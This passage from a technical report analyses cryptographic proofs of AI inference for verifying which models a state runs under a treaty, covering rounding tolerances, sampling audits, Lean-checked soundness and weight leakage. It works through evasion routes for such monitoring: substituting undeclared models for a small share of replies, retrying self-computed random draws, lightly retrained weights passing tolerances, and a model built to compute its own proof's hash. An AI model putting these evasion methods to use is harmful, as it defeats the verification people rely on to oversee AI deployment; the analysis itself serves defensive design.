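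The permitted distance has to depend on the numbers involved. Suppose an operation adds 1,000 and −999, and rounding may have changed each by up to one part in 256. The exact answer is 1, but the computed one can be off by almost 8. A tolerance of a few percent of the answer would reject this honest result, while a tolerance of 8 everywhere would accept large errors in sums of small numbers. Song therefore calculates a separate limit for each output from a rounding contract, a published list of how much error each type of operation may introduce in each number format.

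Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so errors from earlier operations do not accumulate. If the inspector checked only the result of each whole layer, the permitted error for Qwen3-0.6B would typically be about 10⁸⁷ times as large as the change the layer makes, and practically anything would pass. When each operation is checked separately, the limits are typically between 0.4 and 3 percent of the output. When Song simulated a server that had converted the declared weights to FP8, every converted matrix product fell outside its limit.

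The choice of token also needs a tolerance, so the proof accepts any token that an honest engine could have picked, given the possible rounding errors in its scores. In one simulated test with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and fairly large errors, this rule left an average of 2.6 acceptable tokens per step.

Song found no false rejections in 392,928 operations from two small models. It also found none in 1.85 million matrix and expert operations and 1.96 million other rows from five models on a newer chip. A model performs many operations for each token, so the first set covers only about 1,260 token positions in each model, equivalent to six replies of 200 tokens. Song's target is for honest work to fail in at most one reply in a million (2⁻²⁰), and tests of this size can't confirm that rate. The design relies instead on a mathematical argument that honest work always passes if the chip's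 kernels meet the contract.

Kernels do not always satisfy it. Under a default setting, PyTorch, which Song used to run the models, kept the partial results of some long sums in bf16. In two kinds of matrix product in Qwen3-0.6B, 2,268 of 3,024 prompt rows then exceeded their limits, by a factor of up to 31. Changing the setting and computing the final scores more precisely reduced serving speed by only 1.2 to 2.7 percent. Recording the intermediate values reduced it by another 1 to 13 percent in tests on Qwen3-4B. If these figures held for large models, a state would probably prefer this slowdown to that of *Sable*'s integer engine.

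Like FlashProve's looser test for whole replies, the tolerance may let through a declared model that the state has trained a little further. If the new weights changed each operation's output by less than its limit, every check could pass, even though small changes in every layer might add up to different behaviour. Song tested a different model, coarser number formats, skipped layers and shortened context, but not a lightly retrained copy of the declared model, which is the most important test still to run for a treaty. An exact integer proof does not have this problem, because changing a single weight makes it a proof about a different model.

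### What a failed proof gives away

Song's rule that a failure to produce a proof must not depend on secrets is hard to satisfy when an honest prover's computation can fall outside a tolerance. The model's hidden intermediate values determine when this happens, and a simulator could not predict them. The failures therefore leak information even if every proof the prover produces is perfectly zero-knowledge.

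If an honest prover fails on one request in 2²⁰, someone who sends 2²⁰ requests has about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. A failure would let them rule out any candidate model that would never have failed on those prompts. An inspector who audits 300 replies a day would need almost ten years to send that many requests, but she might learn more from each one by looking for prompts on which two candidate models would behave differently. Song points out that the state cannot hide such a failure by announcing an outage, because the timing of the outage would reveal the same information.

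Proving 16-bit replies with an exact integer model would make this much worse, because failures would be common and would occur where the two versions disagree. Serving the integer model avoids nearly all of these failures. *Sable* can still fail if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, but Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause one.

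The inspector has her own reason to want no missing proofs. If the treaty excused one missing proof in a thousand as a numerical accident, the state could use an undeclared model for one reply in a thousand and give the same excuse. With open weights, she could run the model to check whether the excuse was true, but with closed weights she has to trust the state. A small leak seems easier to accept than this loophole, so a treaty should probably treat every missing proof as a possible violation.

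### Which version to declare

A state could register any of three versions of a model: the checkpoint from training, the compressed version its data centres serve, or the integer model the prover uses.

The checkpoint is the natural choice for rules about training, but a commitment to it does not match a proof about another version. Somebody would have to show that converting the registered checkpoint produces the proved model. For an open model, anyone can rerun Solberg's conversion program. But the program uses floating point, so it may occasionally round a weight differently on other hardware, and a single different weight changes the commitment. For a closed model, auditors would have to watch the conversion in a secure room, or the state would have to prove it in zero knowledge.

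Registering the served version ties the declaration to what users receive. Song's commitment covers both the weights exactly as the server stores them and a whole-number form used in proofs. A one-time setup proof shows that the two match. Each number format needs its own commitment, so if the state served each of its forty models in three formats, the declared set would have 120 entries.

With *Sable*, the served version and the integer model are the same, but what the model computes depends on scaling factors and lookup tables as well as weights. The inspectorate must therefore register a digest of these constants beside the model commitment, because otherwise a state could choose the tables later. Similarly, a state could register looser limits in Song's rounding contract than its chips require, so Song sets a public maximum for those limits.

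The safest rule for the inspector is to register the version that both answers users and appears in the proof, and to run the safety tests on that version. A link to the checkpoint is then needed only if the treaty also limits training. Under this rule, the state must register and test the model again whenever it changes the number format to save computing power, even if it has done no further training.

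## Sampling analysis: what proving only a part can show

Proving every reply would take far more chips than serving users does, so an inspector will have to work from samples. She can ask for proofs of randomly chosen replies, which reduces the number of proofs, or for proofs of randomly chosen pieces of the computation behind one reply, which makes each proof smaller.

### Choosing replies at random

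Suppose an undeclared model wrote a share q of the day's replies, and the inspector picks n replies at random and asks for a proof of each. One pick misses the undeclared model with probability 1 − q. All n picks miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so she catches at least one undeclared reply with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1 percent and n is 300, 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049, so she has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Catching one is enough, because soundness means the state cannot produce a valid proof for it.

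The formula does not contain the total number of replies. 300 picks have a 95.3 percent chance of finding a 1 percent share in a log of 10,000 replies, and a 95.1 percent chance in a log of ten billion. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a design for auditing commercial services, relies on the same fact to keep the proving work negligible for a large provider.

The table assumes a service that sends 10 million replies a day.

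| Undeclared share | Undeclared replies per day | Proofs for 95% detection | Proofs for 99% detection | Days to reach 95% at 300 proofs a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 29 | 44 | Less than 1 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 | 459 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 100 |

The last row is the most worrying for a treaty. Guo and colleagues consider only servers that misbehave on at least 10 percent of requests, because they assume a provider that wants to save money and gains little unless it cheats often. A state might want an undeclared model for just a thousand important tasks a day, and 300 daily proofs would have only a 3 percent chance of catching it on any given day. The inspector can do better if those tasks are long. If the thousand replies contain 1 percent of the day's tokens, picking replies in proportion to their length would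 bring the chance back to 95 percent.

Proofs are much better than tests of the text alone at detecting when a provider substitutes another model for a small share of responses. *API-TAIL* (2026), a statistical test for model substitution, treats a small share as the hard case, even though its auditor has the weights of the advertised model. Song reports that another such test fails when the share is 20 percent or less. If the share were 20 percent, requiring proofs for 14 randomly chosen responses would catch at least one substitution 95 times in 100.

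### A complete log and a fair draw

The calculation assumes that the inspector draws from all the replies and that the state cannot influence the draw. One way to arrange this is as follows:

1. The data centre adds every prompt and reply to a log as it serves them.
2. At the end of the day, the state publishes the number of entries and the root of a Merkle tree over them.
3. Only then does a random number that the state could not have predicted select 300 entries.
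4. The state opens those entries and proves each one.

If the state knew the selection before it published the root, it could make sure declared models generated those 300 replies. If it could leave a selected entry unproved without consequences, the sample would again contain only the entries it chose to prove.

The root prevents later changes to the log, but it does not show that the log was complete when the state published it. A reply that never entered the log cannot be selected, however many proofs the inspector requests. She can check whether the log contains replies that she or her colleagues received as ordinary users, and the same formula gives her chance of noticing random omissions. She cannot do this for a service she has no access to, such as one inside a military network, so she would also need some physical check on the data centre's traffic.

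Guo and colleagues avoid the log by having the auditor send requests that look like ordinary users' requests and ask for proofs after the replies arrive. A foreign inspector may find it hard to disguise her requests for several years, and this method would not sample other users' requests.

A check may also miss some of the undeclared replies it examines. If it catches each one with probability d, then qd replaces q in the formula. Guo and colleagues give an example in which 10 percent of replies are false and each check catches a false reply only 1 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of catching at least one false reply then requires about 3,000 audits, compared with 29 if the check never misses.

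### Choosing pieces of one reply

To sample within a reply, the prover cuts the computation into blocks and commits to the numbers that pass between them. A random draw then selects the blocks to prove. A block is bad if its output does not follow from its input and the committed weights. If a share s of the blocks is bad, k independent draws find at least one bad block with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

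Ten random draws find at least one bad block with probability 99.9 percent if half the blocks are bad, but with probability below 10 percent if only 1 percent are. The usefulness of this kind of sampling therefore depends on how much of the computation must be bad to make a reply false. Running a different model would normally make almost every block bad, but a single bad block can be enough to change a reply, because every later block may compute correctly from the wrong numbers it receives.

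Random checks of an encoded weight table are likely to catch a change in even one weight, because the code spreads that change over more than half of the symbols. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that its record of a computation has no such encoding. If one block among 161 is bad, checking one block at random has only a 1 in 161 chance of finding it, however strong the proof of each block is.

That system cuts each layer of a model roughly in half and always proves the blocks that touch the prompt and the answer. In its largest test, on Llama-2-70B, it proved those two blocks and three random ones out of 163. Committing to all the boundaries and proving the five blocks took 1,259 seconds on a server without AI chips. The proof was 4.34 MiB, and checking it took 46 seconds and required no access to the weights. Before the proving, running the integer model took another 48,706 seconds, or 13.5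 hours, for a text of at most eight tokens.

The proof does not hide the weights, and it leaves 158 of the 163 blocks unproved. Three random draws from the 161 candidate blocks would find a single bad block with probability 3/161, or 1.9 percent. If half of the candidates were bad, the draws would still miss all of them about one time in eight. Repeated audits help if the same fault recurs, but finding a single recurring bad block would take 37 audits for a 50 percent chance and 160 for a 95 percent chance.

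*Seal, Then Sample* also measured how the work grows with the number of random blocks, using one short text and TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. The times include committing to the boundaries and proving the two fixed blocks.

| Random blocks proved | Proving time | Proof size | Chance of finding one bad block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 45 | 62.5 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
| 2 of 45 | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% |
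| 5 of 45 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 10 of 45 | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
| 45 of 45 | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

A full proof takes 4.5 times as long as a proof that includes five random blocks, but it is nine times as likely to find a single bad block. For faults that small, an inspector would do better with full proofs of fewer replies than with partial proofs of more. With two bad blocks, the two approaches are about equal, and with three or more, partial proofs find more faults per hour of proving. The break-even point is approximate because each proving time comes from one run and the blocks differ in size.

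Partial proofs therefore suit an inspector who mainly fears that the entire model has been swapped. If the state keeps its record of the computation, she can later ask for proofs of more blocks, up to all of them, under the same commitments.

The time per request can overstate the benefit of proving several requests together. *Seal, Then Sample* proved twelve short TinyLlama requests together in 181.9 seconds, or about 15 seconds each, compared with 99 seconds for one request alone. But all twelve shared one random selection of blocks, so they count as one draw for catching bad blocks.

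### Retries and outside randomness

Both formulas assume that the prover gets only one draw. If it computes the draw itself with the Fiat–Shamir method, it can retry until the sample misses the bad blocks. When a sample misses them one time in three, a cheating prover needs only about three attempts.

*Seal, Then Sample* tested sampling on GPT-2 with two bad blocks among 25 candidates. Ten random draws should have found at least one of them 65 percent of the time. A prover that could retry the draws avoided detection after three attempts on average and sixteen at most, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. All of the system's timed proofs, including the one for Llama-2-70B, used draws that the prover had computed itself, so they would offer almost no protection against a dishonest prover.

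A prover with Q attempts can escape detection with probability up to about Q(1 − s)ᵏ, so k must increase with Q to keep that probability from rising. If half the blocks are bad, each doubling of Q requires one more draw, so allowing for 2⁶⁴ attempts adds 64 draws. If only a tenth are bad, each doubling requires between six and seven more draws.

An outside source of randomness makes these extra draws unnecessary. The state hands over its commitments for a reply. Then either the inspector sends a random number, or both sides use the next value from a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times. A beacon seems better suited to a treaty because other parties can verify afterwards that nobody chose the number. An inspector who sends the number privately needs signed evidence of the exchange to convince anyone else.

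*Seal, Then Sample* requires exactly one accepted set of commitments per request, recorded before anyone can know the random number. If the state could register several sets and pick one later, or choose which beacon value applied, it could again benefit from retrying. The inspectorate must also tie any repeated attempt to the original request.

### The thresholds in FlashProve-Next

Song's design, FlashProve-Next, samples within a reply but also keeps the weights secret. It samples pieces of computation in proportion to the work they take, according to a table that the provider fixes in its model commitment. It samples separately from three pools: computation on the input, computation on the generated tokens, and the choices of tokens. A 500-token reply to a 10,000-token prompt accounts for only about 5 percent of the computation, so checks drawn from a single pool could easily miss it.

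Song's guarantee applies only once the bad share reaches a threshold, 50 percent by default. At that setting, it doesn't cover replies in which just under half of the computation in a pool is bad, or just under half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. Lower thresholds need more draws. The last column of the table is a separate calculation, 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, for a single audit with outside randomness.

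| Threshold | Draws if the prover computes them | Draws with an outside seed | Draws for 99.9% detection in one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 153 | 30 |
| 30% | 615 | 300 | 60 |
| 20% | 981 | 477 | 93 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 1,008 | 198 |

Retries explain only part of the difference between Song's two columns, because the columns also allow different error levels. The design with prover-computed draws allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and a total error of 2⁻⁴⁰. The version with an outside seed allows for 2³⁰ challenges and an error of 2⁻²⁰. If both allowed an error of 2⁻²⁰, the default threshold would need 255 draws without an outside seed and 153 with one.

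Even 153 draws are more than an inspector needs, since at 300 audits a day she would take almost 10,000 years to issue 2³⁰ challenges. If she accepts a 99.9 percent chance of catching a bad reply, she can lower the threshold to 10 percent with 198 draws, fewer than the 315 that the default design needs for a threshold of 50 percent.

Song writes that a provider could stay just below the thresholds on every response and still be accepted. That seems too pessimistic for audits with an outside seed. The proof fails whenever a draw hits a bad piece, and if 10 percent of one pool were bad, 51 draws from it would all miss the bad pieces only about one time in 215. Below the thresholds, Song no longer guarantees detection against a prover with a very large number of attempts.

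In Song's tests of substitute and compressed models against Qwen3-0.6B, all of the computation counted as bad, because a piece of computation also counts as bad if there are faults in the steps just before it. Song excludes one contrived shortcut from the guarantee, and estimates that it could skip about 70 percent of the prefill work while only about 4 percent counted as bad. Nobody has measured how it would affect the quality of replies.

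Rounding tolerances also let a server skip some computation on long texts. Song calculated that a server that knew exactly which parts of attention mattered least could omit 33 to 37 percent of Qwen3-4B's computation at 32,768 tokens and stay within the tolerances. An inspector might accept this, since the remaining computation would still use the declared weights. Tokens from another model would concern her more, so she has good reason to insist on a low threshold for the token pool.

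### How far the sampled proofs have come

Song has produced complete proofs of replies only for small models. The earlier version of the prover made 315 draws for a 152-token text in Qwen3-0.6B. It took 3,878 seconds on a consumer graphics card, about 1,000 times as long as running the model, and the proof was 150 MB.

A newer version makes 153 draws with an outside seed and takes 570 seconds on a card with 84 GB of memory, about 103 times as long as running the model. Its proof is 8 MiB, and checking it takes 11 seconds. Song changed the card, the number of draws and the proof method together, so the times do not show how much time the outside seed saved.

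The newer prover also completed a proof for Qwen3-4B in 273 seconds, but with only six draws, two from each pool. If half of one pool were bad, the reply would still pass this check one time in four. The run shows that the software can handle a model with 4 billion weights, but not how long a proof with the intended number of draws would take.

Song's test on Qwen3-30B-A3B covered only 64 small pieces of weight matrices, which the checker could see. Proving took 1.49 seconds and checking took 23 milliseconds, but these times are a poor guide to how long a complete proof would take for a model of that size. The test also did not link the calculation to the server's reply, so an inspector could not use it to find out which model wrote the reply.

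So far, sampled proofs of a reply have not been faster than full proofs. Song's sampled proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights takes about ten times as long as FlashProve's 58-second proof for Llama 4 Maverick and covers a shorter text, although it also handles floating-point serving and hidden instructions.

It may also scale better. Song projects that opening the weight commitment would add about 50 million table cells for a dense model with 70 billion weights and 110 million for a mixture of experts with 400 billion. Both figures are small compared with the 1.47 billion cells in the present proof for Qwen3-0.6B. The rest of the proof also has to stay manageable, and no complete run on a large model has tested whether it does.

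For now, Song also relies on sampling replies. Proving at most 1 percent of them would keep the proving work roughly equal to the work of serving users. At 1 percent, a service with 10 million replies a day would produce 100,000 proofs a day, over 300 times as many as an inspector needs for a 95 percent chance of detecting undeclared models that produce 1 percent of replies.

### A check that takes milliseconds

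*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof of each sampled piece with direct recomputation. The server commits to all the intermediate values of a run in a Merkle tree. The checker then picks an output value at random, then a random value in the previous layer that feeds into it, and so on back to the input. At each step, the server reveals the values and weights used to compute the chosen value, and the checker recomputes it.

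The path matters because closely related models differ mostly in their later layers. If the checker picked isolated numbers at random, many would come from early layers, where a substitute model may give almost the same values.

For Llama-2-7B, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, and the proof was about 3.4 MB. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof. Anchuri and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weight matrices differ by about 5 percent on average. On 25 texts, the recomputed values differed measurably in every layer group, by about 0.013 in the first and 0.267 in the last. This is encouraging for detecting a retrained model, though a state might change a model much less than Meta did when it trained the chat version.

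The method gives up three things that the inspected state or the inspector would want:

- It has no zero knowledge. Each check reveals roughly 3 MB of weights out of about 14 GB, so a few thousand checks that never overlapped would disclose the whole model.
- It lacks full soundness. The analysis covers a server that honestly runs some other model and commits to what that model computed. If a dishonest server alters only one number in a layer of width N, a single path finds it with probability at most 1/N. For a width of 4,096, the inspector would need more than 12,000 paths to reach 95 percent.
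- It has no secure non-interactive version yet. The checker has to supply the random path after the server commits.

Several attempts by Anchuri and colleagues to forge intermediate values failed, including an attack on Llama-2-7B that tested 3.5 million paths. The researchers say that stronger attacks may exist and leave full soundness for language models as an open problem. There is therefore no fixed share of bad computation above which the scheme guarantees that it will detect an arbitrary cheat.

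They suggest restoring secrecy by proving the chosen path in zero knowledge instead of revealing it. This should take much less work than proving the whole model, but they have not built it, and it would not improve the 1/N limit.

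## Security evidence: machine-checked proofs, leakage and cryptanalysis

Anchuri and colleagues could report only that their own attacks had failed, which gives a rival state little evidence that their scheme is secure. Both FlashProve and Song's FlashProve-Next come with computer-checked mathematical proofs.

A treaty inspector needs to trust the program that checks proofs, because soundness depends on it. A correct checker rejects false statements whatever software the inspected state used. The state needs to trust the program that produces the proofs, because a faulty prover can break zero knowledge by leaking weights while every proof it sends still passes.

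### What the Lean proofs cover

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Pogorelec reports that the FlashProve team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete (an honest prover always passes), sound and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote a slow checker in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem.

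According to the Chinese news article *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), Lean files make up 95.2 percent of the repository, nearly 400 MB, and Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work. A reviewer doesn't have to read all the Lean code, because Lean's kernel checks the proof steps, but does have to read the theorems and every definition they use. If the definition of knowing the weights were too weak, the soundness theorem could be true and still not protect the inspector.

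Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about attacks that Claude found, warns that Lean proofs are very sensitive to the wording of the theorem, which experts often have to check. Some attacks are much easier to confirm, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key.

Lean can also fail. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a soundness bug in the kernel and recommends extra tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. A rival state could run the proofs through a kernel that its own engineers wrote. It would also help if both sides used definitions that neither wrote for this purpose. Lean's *ArkLib*, a library of formally verified proof systems, could become a source of them.

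Song, an independent researcher, has written 28 Lean files with 696 definitions and theorems. The files use only Lean's standard axioms and contain no "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a statement without a proof. Files without such gaps can still omit a claim, so Song labels each technical claim as proved in Lean, proved on paper, assumed, measured, estimated or open.

The Lean part covers the sampling argument, several building blocks of the proof and a property called round-by-round soundness, which requires a cheating prover's chance of getting a lucky challenge to be negligible in each round. This matters because a prover that computes its own challenges with the Fiat–Shamir method can retry each round separately. If a protocol has ten rounds and a cheating prover needs a lucky challenge in every one, each with a chance of one in eight, it succeeds about once in a billion attempts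 in a live exchange. With Fiat–Shamir, it needs only about 80 tries in total.

Other claims matter just as much to a state but rest on weaker evidence. Song gives a pen-and-paper proof that the weight commitment stays secret through any number of proofs. The data centre's chips are assumed to keep to the declared rounding limits. For the newer prover, which makes the 8 MiB proofs, Song lists the simulator as an open problem, so nobody has established that those proofs are zero-knowledge.

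| | FlashProve | Song's design | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Proved in Lean | Partly in Lean, partly on paper | Proved on paper |
| Zero knowledge | Proved in Lean | On paper; open for the newer prover | None |
| Program that checks proofs | Lean reference, tested C++ version | Lean, Rust and Python versions | Tested |
| Program that produces proofs | Tested | Tested | Tested |

### From the theorem to the program

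FlashProve consists of a paper, a protocol written in Lean and a set of programs. Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that all three agree, so someone has to compare them by hand, and the repository includes an interactive viewer for doing this. A faster C++ checker, intended for everyday use, agreed with the Lean checker on every test proof.

That agreement is reassuring about ordinary proofs, but an attacker would look for an input that nobody has tested, such as the rounding values that Solberg's randomised search found in *Sable*. An inspector could use the C++ program for daily checks and also run the Lean one on a random sample of proofs and on any proof that settles a dispute. She could also write a third checker from the published specification, since the same team wrote both existing ones.

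The prover is a bigger problem, because it has no formal verification and its mistakes would harm the inspected state. In the earlier worked example, the prover hid the polynomial g = 75 + 37k + 82k² by adding twice a random polynomial h, and sent 14 + 36k + 100k². Suppose a bug made it reuse h when it proved the same computation again with a multiplier of 3. It would send 34 + 86k + 8k². Subtracting the first message from the second gives h = 20 + 50k + 9k², which reveals g. Both proofs would pass, so the inspector's software would give the state no warning.

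A state therefore has good reason to write its own prover, or at least to audit its source of random numbers. FlashProve's licence allows this, and the inspector does not need to care which prover the state uses.

Proofs about the programs themselves may become practical soon. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A prover that runs on graphics chips is harder to verify than most libraries, and the required property is also harder to prove because it concerns everything an outsider could learn from the output. Verifying a C++ checker seems a more realistic first step.

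The company Succinct has tried machine-checking on VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems and slows the prover by about 3 percent. Dalal writes in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that VEIL relies on thirty pages of new arguments that had not been peer reviewed. Claude's Lean version gave strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, does not consider it a substitute for peer review, because a reviewer would also ask whether the assumptions are reasonable.

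### When the hash function is not random

The most important of these assumptions is that the hash behaves as a truly random function that everyone can query but nobody can describe, even though a real hash function is a short public program. Solberg makes this assumption by calculating *Sable*'s soundness error in the random-oracle model, which security proofs for Fiat–Shamir challenges usually use as well.

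In 2025 cryptographers found a way to prove false statements in some proof systems that apply Fiat–Shamir to GKR, the method that passes claims backwards through the layers. The attack uses a computation that contains the hash function itself, so it can calculate the challenge in advance and adjust its values to suit. The random-oracle proofs remain mathematically correct, but they do not cover this attack because they model the hash as a random function, which has no program that a computation could contain. A Lean proof that made the same assumption would not cover it either.

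In response, some designers advised using a hash that takes more sequential steps than the proved computation can perform, or refusing to prove programs that could compute the hash. Others proposed changes to the Fiat–Shamir method.

An ordinary language model does not compute the hash used in its own proof. But under a treaty the state chooses the weights, and a hostile state could try to build a model that does. That model would need to fit the hash into a fixed number of layers and still pass its safety tests. No attack of this kind on a language-model proof seems to have been published, but researchers should seriously attempt one before a treaty depends on Fiat–Shamir.

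Live challenges would remove the problem. 杨 estimates that one FlashProve proof contains about 2,000 sumchecks. If each took twenty rounds and all ran in sequence, there would be 40,000 exchanges. These would add about 67 minutes if the inspector were abroad and each exchange took a tenth of a second, or 40 seconds if her device were in the same building and each exchange took a millisecond. The state would then want evidence that the device chose its challenges at random, since many protocols are zero-knowledge only under that condition.

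*Sable* uses BLAKE3, a general-purpose hash function, throughout. Solberg accepts a larger circuit for the planned second proof to avoid relying on another hash function. Song uses Poseidon2, which needs far fewer constraints inside a proof but deserves less trust because it is newer and cryptanalysts have had less time to attack it.

### How repeated proofs use up secrecy

A proof can be perfectly zero-knowledge the first time and become unsafe after many repetitions. A small example shows how. The state commits to two weights, 2 and 5, and adds one random number, 30, as a third coefficient:

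f(X) = 2 + 5X + 30X² (modulo 101).

Each proof reveals the value of f at one point. The first shows f(1) = 37. For any two weights, some random number would produce this value, so the inspector learns nothing about them. The second shows f(2) = 31. She can then eliminate the random number, which leaves 3w₀ + 2w₁ = 16 for the weights w₀ and w₁. The third shows f(3) = 85, which gives 8w₀ + 6w₁ = 46. Solving the two equations gives w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 5.

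With more random coefficients, the state could safely answer more often, but each answer uses up one coefficient. Fresh random numbers in later proofs do not help, because the checker has to see the same fixed values of f each time.

*Sable* has no such coefficients. It leaks information about the weights from the first proof, and by Solberg's figure, linear algebra can recover every weight after about 19,000 proofs. Anyone who suspects that the state copied a particular open model can test that guess against a single revealed value.

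An attacker might not need all 19,000 proofs. Each weight in *Sable* lies between −127 and 127, so it carries at most 8 bits of information, whereas each revealed value carries about 31. In principle, about a quarter as many revealed values could determine the weights, which would take roughly 5,000 proofs. Finding the weights from so few values would require solving a very large search problem, which may be infeasible. A cautious state would still treat 19,000 proofs as an upper limit.

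FlashProve's limit of 688,127 batches allows 16.5 million requests if every batch holds 24. A request that the state proves on its own uses as much of the limit as a full batch of 24.

The table shows how long each commitment would last if every audited reply came from the same model. The second row corresponds to proving 1 percent of 10 million daily replies.

| Audited replies per day | *Sable*, one per proof | FlashProve, one at a time | FlashProve, batches of 24 | Song's design |
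|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 63 days | 6.3 years | 145 years | No limit |
| 100,000 | 4.6 hours | 6.9 days | 165 days | No limit |
| 10 million | 2.7 minutes | 1.7 hours | 1.7 days | No limit |

If audits were spread evenly over forty models, each commitment would last forty times as long. FlashProve's limit is therefore no obstacle for an inspectorate that asks for 300 proofs a day. It becomes an obstacle if the state also sells proofs to commercial customers, because those proofs use the same randomness. Proofs count toward the limit no matter who receives them, because treaty parties could pool their files.

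The state must also count correctly. Two data centres that share a commitment need a shared counter, or each could stay under the limit while their total exceeded it. A server restored from an old backup could resume counting from too low a number. The state should probably retire a commitment well before the limit.

Song removes the limit by checking the fixed values inside the proof, where the inspector never sees them, but it needs much more storage. The encoded weights take about 32 bytes per parameter, or 64 with the extra data for rounding limits. At 64 bytes, a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick would need about 26 terabytes, compared with the 232 GB that its 4-bit weights occupy in FlashProve. That much disk space is easy to buy, so a state might well prefer this to a counter that must never be wrong. However, the state would have to rely on Song's pen-and-paper proof, whereas FlashProve's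 limited commitment has machine-checked zero knowledge.

Proofs that fail can leak information too, and no amount of randomness in the commitment prevents that.

### A forgery tomorrow or a leak tomorrow

Many older methods rely on the difficulty of finding discrete logarithms or factoring large numbers, both of which a large quantum computer could do quickly with Shor's algorithm. Such a computer could be used to break the binding of Pedersen commitments, the pairing-based commitment that Solberg attributes to zkLLM, and membership proofs based on elliptic curves or products of primes.

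What an attacker gains depends on the property that breaks. Take the Pedersen commitment c = gᵐhʳ. A quantum computer could find the secret number s for which h = gˢ. The state could then open c to any other value m′ by using

r′ = r + (m − m′)/s.

The state could register a tested model today and open the same commitment to an untested one in ten years. But by the same formula, every possible m′ fits c equally well, so even unlimited computing power could not reveal which value the state committed to in an old Pedersen commitment.

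No commitment can protect both the prover and the verifier against unlimited computing power. If every model fits the commitment c, someone with enough computing power can open c to the wrong model, and if only one model fits, they can find it. One side therefore always has to rely on a computational problem staying hard.

It is better for the inspector to carry that risk. A broken binding matters only for proofs made after the break. Earlier proofs are still good evidence if the inspectorate stored them with reliable dates, and states can register their models again under a new scheme. If the hiding property breaks, there is no such remedy, because the inspector already has the files. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. An inspectorate's archive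 would suit this purpose well, since the state itself delivers 300 new proofs to it every day.

How much this worries a state depends on how long its weights stay valuable. A ten-year-old model may have little commercial value, but it could still reveal how the state trains its models or help someone find inputs that defeat a successor's safeguards.

Using two schemes at once protects against forgery better than it protects the weights. If the state had to prove each reply under two commitments with unrelated assumptions, it could forge a proof only by breaking both, but an attacker could get the weights by breaking just the weaker one.

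Hash-based systems look safer against quantum computers because Shor's algorithm does not apply to them. The best known general attack, Grover's algorithm, only cuts the number of search steps to roughly its square root. For *Sable*'s error of 2⁻¹⁰³, a forger would need about 2⁵¹·⁵ steps instead of 2¹⁰³. That would take about 100 years on a quantum computer that evaluated a million hashes a second, which is far beyond any existing machine. Splitting the search across 10,000 such computers would make it only about 100 times faster, so it would still take about a year. At FlashProve's target of 128-bit security, the attack would need about 2⁶⁴ steps, or more than half a million years on one such computer. A treaty meant to last for decades should probably require a margin closer to FlashProve's than to *Sable*'s.

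Hiding in hash-based systems also depends on easily overlooked details. Song protects each column of encoded weights with a 256-bit random number, which even Grover's algorithm would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find. The one-time setup proof generates its masks from an AES-256 key, so its secrecy depends on that cipher remaining secure, although the rest of the design uses a different primitive.

### The announcements of December 2026

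AI models have started to find cryptographic weaknesses that ordinary computers can exploit, so quantum computers are not the only threat. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

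The findings announced in December do concern cryptography in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods, say that the US post-quantum standards are unaffected, and plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. The standards agency NIST (2026) had assessed Anthropic's separate research on lattices, another branch of cryptography, and said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

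None of these statements names an algorithm, so they do not show that any particular proof system is broken or safe. Valsorda infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably weaker than people thought, but the NSA has not said so. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes the NSA telling operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, including pairing-based cryptography, and points out that an unapproved algorithm is not necessarily insecure. NIST's confidence does not show whether a particular proof system is safe either, because its post-quantum standards cover encryption keys and signatures, not proofs of inference.

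A treaty should therefore include a procedure for replacing a hash function or commitment scheme at short notice. Computing new FlashProve commitments for forty models of 400 billion weights each would take one machine about 26 hours. The state would also have to prove that each new commitment contains the same weights as the old one. It must do this while the old commitment is still binding, because afterwards it could substitute a different model's weights and still produce a valid proof.

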